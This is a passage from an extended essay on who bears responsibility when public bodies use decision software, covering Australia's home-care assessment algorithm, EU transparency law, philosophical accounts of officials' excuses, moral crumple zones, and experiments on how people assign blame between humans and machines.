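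In October 2025 an official was considering whether the algorithm met a recommendation of the Robodebt royal commission about independent expert scrutiny. In the email, which the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released, the official wrote that such scrutiny would be possible because the algorithm was "not a black box model". The official also acknowledged that the published rules left out the regression equations, and added that the department had done the same with its residential care formula.

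A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said the whole assessment tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent, EconoTimes reports. The official was right about the model, since a specialist who has the regression equations can normally follow them, but the Ombudsman was also right that people outside the department could not see enough of it. The official's point weakens the department's position, because if the model was open to scrutiny, its complexity was no reason to leave the equations out.

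The Ombudsman welcomed the information about the algorithm the department had published on 6 October 2026, but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. They should be able to take a client's recorded answers, apply the published method and get the same funding level. Fries did essentially this for Jacobs and exposed a fault the department had missed.

Even a complete formula would not explain each client's funding level. The department's prepared answers for staff described a set of rules that turns an assessor's entries into a funding level. An assessor could repeat this description to a client and still be unable to tell him why he was at level 3 instead of level 4. She would also need to see which of his answers had kept him below level 4.

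### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions covered by Article 22. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description or an explanation of the individual result. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

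A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that the customer could not be relied on to pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to explain to what extent different data would have changed the outcome. In the invented case, the office could tell the woman that she would have kept her 32 hours with a mobility score of 3.

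The court also held that a company relying on a trade secret must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. Under this approach, Idaho's initial refusal would have opened a dispute over how much to disclose.

The case concerned a private contract, but the regulation also covers public bodies. However, the right depends on Article 22, so a public body may avoid it by maintaining that its software only assists a human decision. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, Britain's benefits department has stressed that it makes no automated decisions and uses automation only for rule-based processing steps. JUSTICE found that the lack of transparency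 about the department's algorithms made it hard to understand why wrong decisions were happening. A claimant with an unexplained payment has the same difficulty whether the software makes the decision or only assists with it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final decision. The person affected can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, so a benefits office cannot simply send the claimant to its software supplier.

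Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for systems used in benefits. These include the rules that define which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter and would not be postponed, so a claimant who relied on it before the other rules took effect might first have to argue that it already applied to any systems.

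Software that only carries out rules written by people probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI. A claimant whose benefit depends on a simple income calculation would then have to rely on national administrative law, which in many European countries already requires officials to give reasons for a refusal.

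## When "the system decided" is a fair excuse

A nurse in Arkansas who could neither explain a cut in home care nor restore the hours seems to have had a good excuse. Officials seldom spell the excuse out, but it amounts to an argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control it and foresee it.
2. I could neither control nor foresee this outcome.
3. Therefore I am not responsible for it.

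The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The official claims that she lacked both control and foresight, though lacking either would be enough. But the conclusion is only that she is not responsible for the refusal. Someone else may be responsible for it, and she may still be responsible for other things that happened at the counter.

### Control and foresight

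The political theorist Dennis Thompson has examined officials' excuses since *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) sets out the standard view that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Philosophers still disagree about the exact conditions, including whether responsibility requires free will (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility*), but an official's excuse rarely depends on that dispute.

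Thompson excuses fewer officials than the word "control" suggests. In a hypothetical office, software puts proposed refusals in a shared queue for five officials. Any of them may approve the next one, and they always do. An official who approves a wrongful refusal can truthfully say that it would have happened without her. Thompson rejects this excuse because the other four could use it too, leaving nobody responsible for a refusal that one of the five had signed. He counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nothing else been enough to produce that outcome. By that test, the official helped to cause the refusal, even though a colleague would have approved it if she hadn't.

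The official who answers the phone a week after the decision had no part in it, but she may still contribute to what happens next. This is why Thompson wants people to describe outcomes precisely. "He lost his benefit in March" describes only the decision, but "he missed the appeal deadline because nobody mentioned it" may describe her own omission.

When officials say they had no choice, Thompson thinks they usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The Serbian social workers who feared punishment for contradicting the registry were in a similar position. They could still have contradicted it, but the risk of punishment reduces their blame. An official whose regulation fixes a payment at 300 a month has a better excuse, because she has no lawful way to pay more.

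Foresight is harder to judge. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that an organisation cannot legitimately blame people for a system's outputs if those people cannot check them. That protects an official who sees only a total on a screen. But Thompson holds that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

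He was writing about people with the power to take precautions, and it would be harsh to expect as much of a new recruit at a counter. But experience makes some problems foreseeable. A social worker who knows that poor families often leave scrapped cars on the register can predict how the registry will affect them. After ten calls about the same error, an official can hardly call the eleventh unforeseeable. If she still can't correct it, her only excuse is her lack of control.

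### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why people so often fail to answer for the harm computer systems do. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she held that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty actions caused it, and she described four barriers to blaming them. She and three co-authors returned to these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

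She called one barrier "many hands", the phrase Thompson had used. In Arkansas a professor designed the algorithm, a vendor installed it, the department chose the hours for each group, and a nurse typed in the answers. Of these, Tammy Dobbs met only the nurse, who had the least influence over the number of hours. This supports the nurse's excuse but does not excuse everyone. The process seemed impossible to understand until someone asked the designer to work through a single case.

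Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software that is nobody's fault. Nissenbaum used the word to cover errors in modelling and design as well as coding. Statistical models make the habit easier to defend because some of their errors are expected. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tool for detecting skin cancer that is right 94 percent of the time. Its developers can dismiss each missed cancer as part of the expected 6 percent.

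If a benefits office put 10,000 claims through a tool with the same accuracy, about 600 would be wrong. The office could have foreseen that number, even though an official could not have foreseen which claims would be wrong. Software experts quoted in the *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) expected every system to fail sometimes. One strategy they discussed was to let the operator interpret what is happening and adjust it. An office that expects 600 errors and gives nobody the means to correct them has in effect chosen to leave them uncorrected.

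Nissenbaum also warned against making the computer a scapegoat. Computers now do work that people in positions of responsibility used to do, and people who have found one explanation for a harm tend to underestimate the human part in it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a bullet helps cause a death but has no intentions.

Even people who know how programs work can forget this. In *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), 83 percent of 29 male computer science students attributed decisions or intentions to computers, and 21 percent consistently held computers morally responsible. The sample is too small and old to show how common such beliefs are among officials today. An official who says "the system decided" may also be explaining what happened without blaming the computer, just as a bus driver can say that a fallen tree caused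 a delay without holding the tree responsible.

The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim liability for what the products do. When the owner of a formula refuses to show it to the official, she has a better excuse, because she cannot foresee its errors. The secrecy does not excuse the owner. Cooper and colleagues add that companies make scapegoats of the people who use their systems, which is close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

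### Bandura and the wish to be blameless

It may seem unkind to ask why an official with a good excuse wants one. The psychologist Albert Bandura spent much of his career on the related question of how people with ordinary moral standards harm others without condemning themselves. One of his answers was displacement of responsibility, in which people see their actions as coming from an authority's orders and so don't feel personally responsible for them. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which Milgram ordered people to punish someone more and more severely and told them he took full responsibility.

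Bandura distinguished displacement from diffusion, in which people divide up a harmful task until each part seems harmless. Both can easily happen in a public office, where one official enters the data, another answers the phone, and each can think of the decision as the system's. Bandura also notes that the passive voice can make harmful acts look like the work of nameless forces, and he quotes a driver who told police that a telephone pole had been approaching and struck his car. "Your payment has been stopped" similarly leaves out the person who stopped it.

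Sutherland links "computer says no" to what behavioural scientists call defensive decision-making, in which people, often without realising it, care more about protecting themselves than about making a good decision.

There is less evidence that this happens at a benefits counter. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, studied 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 near Rome. They asked the children how far they agreed with 32 excuses for bad behaviour, four for each of eight mechanisms, and found that those who agreed more tended to be more aggressive and delinquent. The answers did not separate into the eight mechanisms, so the study cannot show what displacement does by itself. A computer also cannot tell an official that it accepts responsibility, as Milgram told his participants he did. Her manager can, or she may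 infer that the office accepts responsibility because it bought the software and told her to use it. Bandura's account of displacement is plausible for frontline officials, but these studies did not test it on them.

Suppose an official says "I can't change it" mainly to feel better about a refusal. This is deflection, an attempt to move responsibility from herself to the system, but it can be justified. If the regulation fixes the payment at 300, she can't change it, whatever her motive. Her motive is a reason to check what she says, but whether it is true depends only on the regulation. The Australian officials who cancelled unemployment payments after the law changed probably believed that they had to, but their sincerity doesn't show that they were right.

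An official's motive does matter when it stops her from finding out what she has the power to do. Bandura describes superiors who avoid asking obvious questions so that they won't learn what they don't want to know. An official can do the same by never opening the part of the manual that might give her a power she would then have to use. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and hers would be deliberate.

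Bandura also observed that a good functionary needs a strong sense of responsibility, because someone who disowned all responsibility would work only when ordered to. In his description, the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors and no responsibility for the harm they cause. An official can be conscientious in this way for years without asking what she owes the person at the counter.

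### What an official without power still owes

Even if a frontline official had no power over a refusal, she may still be able to listen to the claimant, record that he disputes the decision, correct a wrong entry, tell him how and by when to appeal, and report the fault if it keeps happening. Staff at the help centre in Anderson, Indiana, didn't need the power to override a decision to check whether Sheila Perdue had brought the right documents, so "I couldn't change the decision" does not explain why they refused to check.

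The philosopher John Ladd called the attitude behind such refusals "task responsibility", the belief that a person answers only for one narrowly defined job. The computing ethicist Donald Gotterbarn applies the idea to software developers in an essay reprinted in *Computer Ethics* (Weckert, 2007). He imagines a developer, Joanne, who designs screens for a government accounting system. The screens contain every field the contract requires, but in a different order from the clerks' paper forms, so the clerks must switch between several screens to enter a single form. Joanne could say that getting the forms was not her job. The clerks complain so much that the government returns to its old, more wasteful system.

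Gotterbarn also borrows Ladd's distinction between negative responsibility, which is about who deserves blame, and positive responsibility, which is about what people ought to do for those their work affects. Several people can have positive responsibility at once, and none of them loses it because someone else is more to blame. So a benefits official can be blameless for a refusal and still have a responsibility to do something about it. Gotterbarn expects more of professionals than of ordinary tradespeople, and a call-centre worker on a short contract may not belong to any profession. But even without a professional code, she should tell a claimant about an appeal deadline.

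An official has each of these duties only if she has the power to carry it out, which is the same test of control that applied to the refusal. The Serbian social workers, for example, could not correct the registry themselves. An official who cannot change an entry has a duty only to tell the claimant which office can, and one who cannot add a note to the file has no duty to add one.

Defenders of junior staff can reply that much of what the staff can still do is either useless or bad for them. A note is useless if nobody reads it, and advice to appeal may not be worth much either, since few of the Arkansas appeals seem to have succeeded. If 20 callers a day dispute a decision and each note takes three minutes, the official needs an extra hour, which her manager may count as slow work. The Robodebt staff whose managers told them to shut up had reason to think that reporting a fault would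 hurt their careers.

There is also an argument from fairness. Schmitz and Bryson describe a "public service bargain", an idea from Hood and Lodge (2006), in which officials give up some discretion in exchange for less responsibility. An official who has kept to the bargain might reasonably resent being told to advocate for the claimant in her own time.

The reply succeeds against some of the duties, since it would be unreasonable to blame a temporary worker for failing to report a scheme to the press or to keep a private record of every suspicious case. It is much weaker against the duty to tell a claimant that he has fifteen days to appeal, because that takes one sentence and he may lose his only remedy without it. A note can also be useful later, when a tribunal or an ombudsman asks for the file, and the official who writes it can seldom rule this out. But she should not overstate what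 the note will do. A claimant who hears "I've passed it on" may wait for an answer until the deadline has passed, so it is clearer to say "I've made a note, but you still need to appeal."

The claimant never agreed to the bargain between the official and her employer. That bargain can settle what the office may demand of its staff and whom it may discipline, but it cannot cancel what the official owes to the claimant. It is also fair to claimants only if someone higher up accepts the responsibility that the official has given up.

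### Three officials, one sentence

Suppose three public bodies each cut a man's benefit because their software counted a one-off insurance payment for a burst pipe as income. When he phones them, an official at each one tells him, "The system decided, and I can't change it."

Nora, who takes the first call, can't change the result, because the regulation counts every payment over 500 as income, without exception. Both halves of her sentence are true, so she has a complete excuse for the cut. If she then tells him how to challenge it, he has no reason to blame her. If she hangs up without telling him and he misses the deadline, she is partly responsible for that, though still not for the cut.

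Petra works under a regulation that lets her disregard one-off payments, but she doesn't know it. Her "I can't" is false, though she isn't lying. Her excuse depends on why she doesn't know. If the rule changed last month and her manual still contains the old one, she is blameless, and the person who should have updated the manual is probably at fault. If the office sent her two messages about the change and she deleted them unread, she was negligent. Thompson thinks the standard of negligence should depend partly on how much is at stake, so Petra should take more care over somebody's food money than over a parking permit.

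Simon has the same power as Petra and knows it, but he doesn't use it because he would have to spend ten minutes writing a justification and it is nearly five o'clock. He did not cause the original cut, but he is partly responsible for every week it continues because he could end it. He has also lied to the man, which makes the man less likely to ask anyone else.

If Simon's manager had threatened to dismiss anyone who used the power, Simon would have a partial excuse for leaving the cut in place. He would have much less of an excuse for blaming the system, because "I'm not allowed to" would have been true and nearly as short. That answer might also have led the man to complain about the manager's instruction.

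On the phone, the man can't tell these officials apart. He would learn more by asking what stops them and who could change the result. Nora can name the regulation. Petra may check and find that she was wrong. Simon has to either admit that he could change the result or invent a more specific lie, which is riskier because someone can check it.

The difference between Petra and Simon should not affect the man's money. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountability, where a blameworthy person answers for a harm, from liability, where someone compensates the victim. Under strict liability, a victim can get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. If Petra's and Simon's offices owed the man his benefit, they should pay it whether or not their officials have good excuses. Otherwise a claimant would be worse off for having dealt with an honest but badly trained official.

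### Designers, managers and ministers

Nora's excuse shifts responsibility to the people who wrote the regulation and locked the screen. They controlled what she could do, so they cannot use the same excuse. They are responsible even if they did not foresee this man's burst pipe, because a rule without exceptions was bound to treat some insurance payments as income. If they considered that and decided that a simple rule was worth the hardship, they may have been right, but then they should defend the decision themselves and not leave it to Nora.

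Designers turn a law into something software can measure, and often have to use a proxy, such as a registered car as a sign of wealth. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that designers and buyers of software have an incentive to choose proxies that are cheap or convenient, because other people bear much of the harm from errors. Outsiders often cannot tell how hard it would have been to do better, so a public body can underinvest for years without anyone noticing. A designer may have his own excuse, for instance if he warned the department that a proxy was poor and it told him to go ahead.

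Managers decide whether officials know about their powers and have time to use them, so Petra's ignorance and some of Simon's haste may be their managers' fault. Schmitz and Bryson argue that gaps in responsibility, which they call "ethics sinks", result from design decisions and are not inherent in the technology. They want the people who answer for a decision to have both something to lose and room to decide. An official whose manager removes her discretion but still disciplines her for bad outcomes has only the first.

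Ministers can plead ignorance of what was happening at the counter. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that Robodebt, Australia's automated debt system, insulated the Cabinet from the effects of its own policy, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. The comparison with a manual system is a guess. The insulation is plausible, but it excuses ministers only if other people kept the facts from them. Anyone who knowingly approved a design that kept officials from seeing payslips gave up a source of warnings. But a senior official misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme, and a minister who relied in good faith on the resulting report has a better excuse than that official.

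Blaming "the structure" can also be a way to deflect responsibility. Thompson criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to blame individuals. One of its chairs later explained that naming them would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political calculation but thinks an inquiry must also examine individual failures, if only to distinguish them from the organisation's defects.

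He concedes that searching for the designers often leads back to many hands. Some have left, some knew about the defect but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know. He also accepts that the harm can be greater than the sum of the individual faults. He proposes making named people responsible in advance for monitoring how an organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. They need to know the organisation well and be independent enough to criticise it. These requirements conflict because the people who know an office best tend to have friends there.

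Thompson admits that it is ironic to solve a problem of many hands by adding more people. But the Australian employment department could have benefited from one more person in 2022, when nobody there had the job of comparing the amended law with the software.

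## Moral crumple zones and who gets blamed

When an official says "the system decided", she shifts responsibility from herself to the software. Responsibility can also shift from the software to a person, as the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. This protects the technology's reputation rather than a person, and it can happen whether or not anyone plans it.

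She attributes this to a gap between control and responsibility. Engineers have moved much of the control of an airliner from the pilot to software, so the people who design, manage and regulate that software now help determine what the aircraft does. But the American rule has remained for decades that the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft and has final authority over it. An official who signs a decision produced by software may be in a similar position, at least on paper.

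### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier.

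The operators could see very little of this. Nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed, and the operators had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission on the accident also described systemic problems, but wrote that without "human failures" it would have been a minor incident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed a control room that misled them, and the managers who had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and kept the reactor running.

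Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for France in 2009 and flew into ice crystals that blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so control passed to the pilots, in a mode without the usual protection against a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots pulled it up. The cockpit made the mistake hard to notice because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The computer also stopped announcing a stall when the nose was extremely high, because it treated the reading as invalid, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

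French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit feedback, and the crew's training and responses among the causes. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks certification encourages such one-sided verdicts. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, the machine has not failed by that standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

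This is probably the most useful part of her argument for public offices, because they have similar standards. The Australian employment department tested its software against the department's own business rules, and the software could pass while unlawfully cancelling payments. If a system has passed all its tests, a wrong decision looks like a mistake by whoever entered the data.

The accidents are also a weaker match for frontline work because the reactor operators and pilots had far more control than a nurse in Arkansas who could not change a client's hours. The operators and pilots had working controls and used them wrongly, so "human error" was at least part of the truth.

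### Blame that moves in opposite directions

In a moral crumple zone, blame moves from the system to the human. In "computer says no", the human moves it to the system.

The two cases differ in more than who or what gets blamed, however. An official who blames the system speaks for herself, usually to one claimant, at about the time of the refusal. In a crumple zone, managers, manufacturers, investigators and journalists blame the operator afterwards, in front of the public or a court, and the operator may not speak at all. That blame is also unfair by definition, since Elish uses the term where the person had limited control, whereas "the system decided" may be true.

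Blaming the software and blaming the clerk both tend to benefit the people who wrote the rule or locked the screen. A claimant angry with the software and a newspaper angry with the clerk are equally unlikely to ask who those people are.

The term's meaning has begun to change. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that regulations which treat AI agents as able to decide or understand create a moral crumple zone, in which accountability passes to "a non-existent subject". The worry is reasonable, but it concerns people who blame the machine, which is the reverse of what Elish meant and much closer to "computer says no".

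Blame for a single decision can move in both directions because different speakers address different audiences. Suppose software gives a woman 20 hours of home care a week, and the assessor tells her that the system decided and nothing can be done. Three months later the woman falls while she is alone, and a newspaper asks why she had so little help. The department replies that the hours depend on what the assessor recorded. The assessor has blamed the software when speaking to the client, and the department has pointed to the assessor when speaking to the public. Both statements are accurate, since the software set the hours from the assessor's answers, but neither identifies who decided how many hours those answers should bring.

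### What the Australian health department said

The dispute over home care funding in Australia resembles this example, although the department's words were milder. After The Guardian reported in February 2026 on complaints about the assessment tool, a spokesperson said the algorithm "does not replace assessor input and relies on assessors documenting their advice" in the tool first. The spokesperson added that assessors "still play a critical role" in good outcomes through their clinical judgement and communication skills. At the time, the department did not let assessors change the level of ongoing support that the tool produced.

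Critics read the department's statement as blaming assessors, though it did not say that assessors had made mistakes or that wrong results were their fault. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* paraphrased the statement as meaning that any error by the tool was the assessor's fault. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, also thought the department was blaming assessors and said it had missed the point, because an assessor's input might be right and the output "entirely wrong". The Medical Republic asked the department whether it meant to blame assessors and had received no reply by its deadline.

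The department's answer can also be read more innocently, as a response to the charge that an algorithm had taken over from clinicians. The obvious reply to that charge is that clinicians still carry out the assessments. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, gave an MP nearly the same answer when she complained that clinicians could not override the tool, according to HelloCare (2026). In June he went further and told radio listeners that a person does every assessment, usually in the client's home, according to the transcript published by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026).

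But reassuring people about who enters the answers doesn't address a complaint about what the formula does with them. If an assessor correctly records that a man can't shower alone, and the formula gives that fact too little weight, her skill can't prevent the error. Someone told that good outcomes depend on skilled assessors might still conclude that a bad outcome comes from a bad assessor. So the critics were right about what the statement could lead people to think, even if they overstated what the department had said.

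Ryan's distinction between input and output also gives a fair way to assign blame. An assessor who recorded the wrong answer is at least partly responsible for what followed. But if her answers were right, stressing her role makes her more visible without giving her more control.

In a Senate committee, Senator David Pocock asked what assessors were for if they could not override the tool and their qualitative remarks did not affect its result. The Medical Republic summed up the evidence as showing that the people are there to run the algorithm. A client may therefore hear from the assessor that the tool decided, while the minister assures radio listeners that a person does every assessment. Both statements can be true, but the client still does not know who could give her more help.

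The department has since let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but they still can't overrule the tool, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. When every answer was accurate but the level is still too low, this tempts the assessor to change a true answer to a false one. The client may then get the right care, but the assessor is responsible for the false entry. An auditor who later found it could fairly call it human error, and the formula that prompted it would look sound.

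### Caseworkers who make up for the software

Officials may also have to do extra work because of a system's faults. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on a two-year ethnography at a child-welfare agency in the United States. Caseworkers collected information about families, entered it into algorithms and used the results in serious decisions. When the tools worked badly, the caseworkers had to do "repair work", restoring the disrupted procedures and decisions themselves, under pressure from the organisation and without extra time.

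In this practical sense, the caseworkers had to answer for what the algorithms produced. This is a real burden, but it is different from blame, because a caseworker can spend an evening correcting a tool's mistakes without anyone accusing her of causing them.

Repair can also make a tool look better than it is. Saxena and Guha cite research on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child maltreatment. Its designers wanted to reduce bias among call screeners, but the researchers found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that the screeners reduced this bias by overriding them. Anyone who looked only at the final decisions would credit the tool with the screeners' corrections, while still attributing the screeners' mistakes to the screeners.

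*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar burden on workers who must reconcile a tool's rules with their professional judgement. It also argues that keeping a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors, while suppliers disclaim responsibility for harm. On this view, a whole organisation can be the crumple zone. An Australian assessment organisation that depends on a government contract might be in that position, as might a call-centre company.

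Child welfare cases can end in sudden, public disaster, while benefit cases mostly do not. Saxena and Guha note that agencies come under harsh scrutiny both for taking children from their parents and for failing to protect a child who needed it. If a child died after a caseworker relied on a low risk score, reporters would probably be asking about the caseworker within days, but working out what was wrong with the score could take a year.

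### Whom people blame in experiments

Researchers have tested whether people blame the human or the machine, and their results conflict.

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. In the main cases, a human and a machine shared control, one as the main driver and the other as a backup who could intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility on a scale up to 100. If only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake added 64 points. If both had made mistakes, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine, and a second study with 382 participants found almost the same gap. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants, the gap was only 2.6 points. The direction of the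 effect was consistent, but its size clearly depends on details of the study.

The machine also got less blame for the same mistake when a human shared control. When the machine was the main driver, its blame score was 57 with a human backup and 68 when a machine filled both roles. If people judge public bodies in the same way, having a human sign off on decisions would protect the software's reputation even if the human never improved them.

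The distinction between one mistake and two matters for officials. A Polish counsellor who accepted a profile she knew was wrong resembles the backup driver who could have braked, so people would probably blame her more than the software. An aged care assessor who recorded everything correctly made no mistake and should get little blame. Awad and colleagues told their participants who had done what, but outside the experiment people can draw this distinction only if they know that the assessor had no power to override the result.

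Even for cars, the pattern is disputed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts these findings with those of Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more in all the situations they tested. It also sensibly separates moral blame from financial responsibility, since someone may think that an official behaved badly and still expect the office to pay.

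Who carries out the harmful act also affects blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios that included hacking by a human or an AI system. In one condition, 86 participants gave the human an average blame rating of 94 and the AI 25. When the human had a medium degree of agency, whichever of the two did the hacking got more of the blame. By the same principle, an official who presses "approve" might attract more blame than a colleague who reads out the same result over the telephone.

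### Delegating to a machine

Most of these studies used imaginary cases, but *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real money. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was an algorithm for 73 of them and another participant for 76, and the algorithm made as many errors as the people in the room. Participants could raise or cut the pay of the person who had chosen for them by up to €4, and they stated what they would do for each possible choice and result.

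After a bad result, people who had relied on their own work received an average of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the machine received €1.30, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human made almost no difference, with averages of €0.73 and €0.83. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

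The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The average adjustment was positive even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly meant a smaller reward. The paper also does not test whether the machine's advantage of 44 cents was reliably larger than the human delegate's 10 cents. The difference is about 35 cents, and the published figures imply a standard error of roughly 27 cents, so it could easily be due to chance.

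The result is also hard to apply to a counter clerk, because she did not choose to delegate anything. The participants resemble a minister or manager who decides to buy the software. If the effect is real, it gives ministers and managers a reason to automate unpopular decisions. The participants did not clearly exploit it, since 56 percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to the human, a difference that was not significant.

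By contrast, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when a decision-maker followed advice, participants assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI. The scores were 37.5 for the human and 35.0 for the AI when the advice was generous, and 37.8 and 35.7 when it was selfish. These gaps are too small to matter much to an official who hopes an AI adviser will take the blame.

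### Public decision-makers and their advisers

Some American experiments come closer to a public office. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone, and in the others the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people, following the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame, as legal scholars had feared it would. Respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm slightly more than one who had decided alone, by about 9 percent of the scale. The increase was about 6 percent for a judge who had ignored the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver.

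The source of the advice made no significant difference. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less. Blaming one party more does not necessarily mean blaming the other less, so an official who makes a claimant angry with the computer may leave him no less angry with her.

A repeat of the experiment with 1,423 people found differences in the same direction, but they were too small to distinguish from chance. Some respondents apparently assigned more blame to a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought the judge had given up a duty to use personal judgement. This explanation is tentative because the statistical method behind it is sensitive to other influences, but it suggests that "the computer advised it" is a poor defence for someone whose job requires personal judgement.

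Vignettes about biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare produced a different result. Advice from either an AI system or a person made people hold the human decision-maker less responsible, by about the same amount. This is only a guess, but perhaps people see a biased adviser as the source of a biased decision, while they expect a judge to recognise a dangerous driver without help. It is still unclear whether the public will excuse an official for following the software.

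### Feeling responsible without a choice

These studies measured what other people thought of a decision-maker, but Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked the people who were at least nominally in charge. Their 274 participants watched a simulated delivery drone go through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, but for some groups the software greyed out all but four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action. The last emergency always ended in a crash.

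Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with more. They also felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so even a narrow choice was enough to keep people feeling responsible.

This is the closest of these experiments to the position of an official who can only accept what the software proposes, and it makes it easier to believe that her "it wasn't me" is sincere. But the participants were not experts, no real drone crashed, and feeling responsible is not the same as being responsible. It is also unclear whether the participants shifted responsibility to the software, because the paper's abstract reports no change in judgements of the AI between the groups, while its results section reports a significant difference.

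Participants rejected all the actions on the screen in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Rejecting them could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues call it a "pseudo-choice". A public office can create a pseudo-choice too, by adding a "disagree" button that doesn't send the case to anyone. Participants with only one option made the best decisions because the software always kept the correct action available, but in a real office the one remaining option may be wrong.

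### What a vignette leaves out

None of these experiments put a claimant in front of a frontline official. Participants learned from a vignette who made the mistake and what each person could have done, which are the facts that claimants and officials argue about. Participants also had nothing to lose. A claimant may hide his anger because he may need the same official's goodwill next month, or he may shout at her because she is the only person who answers.

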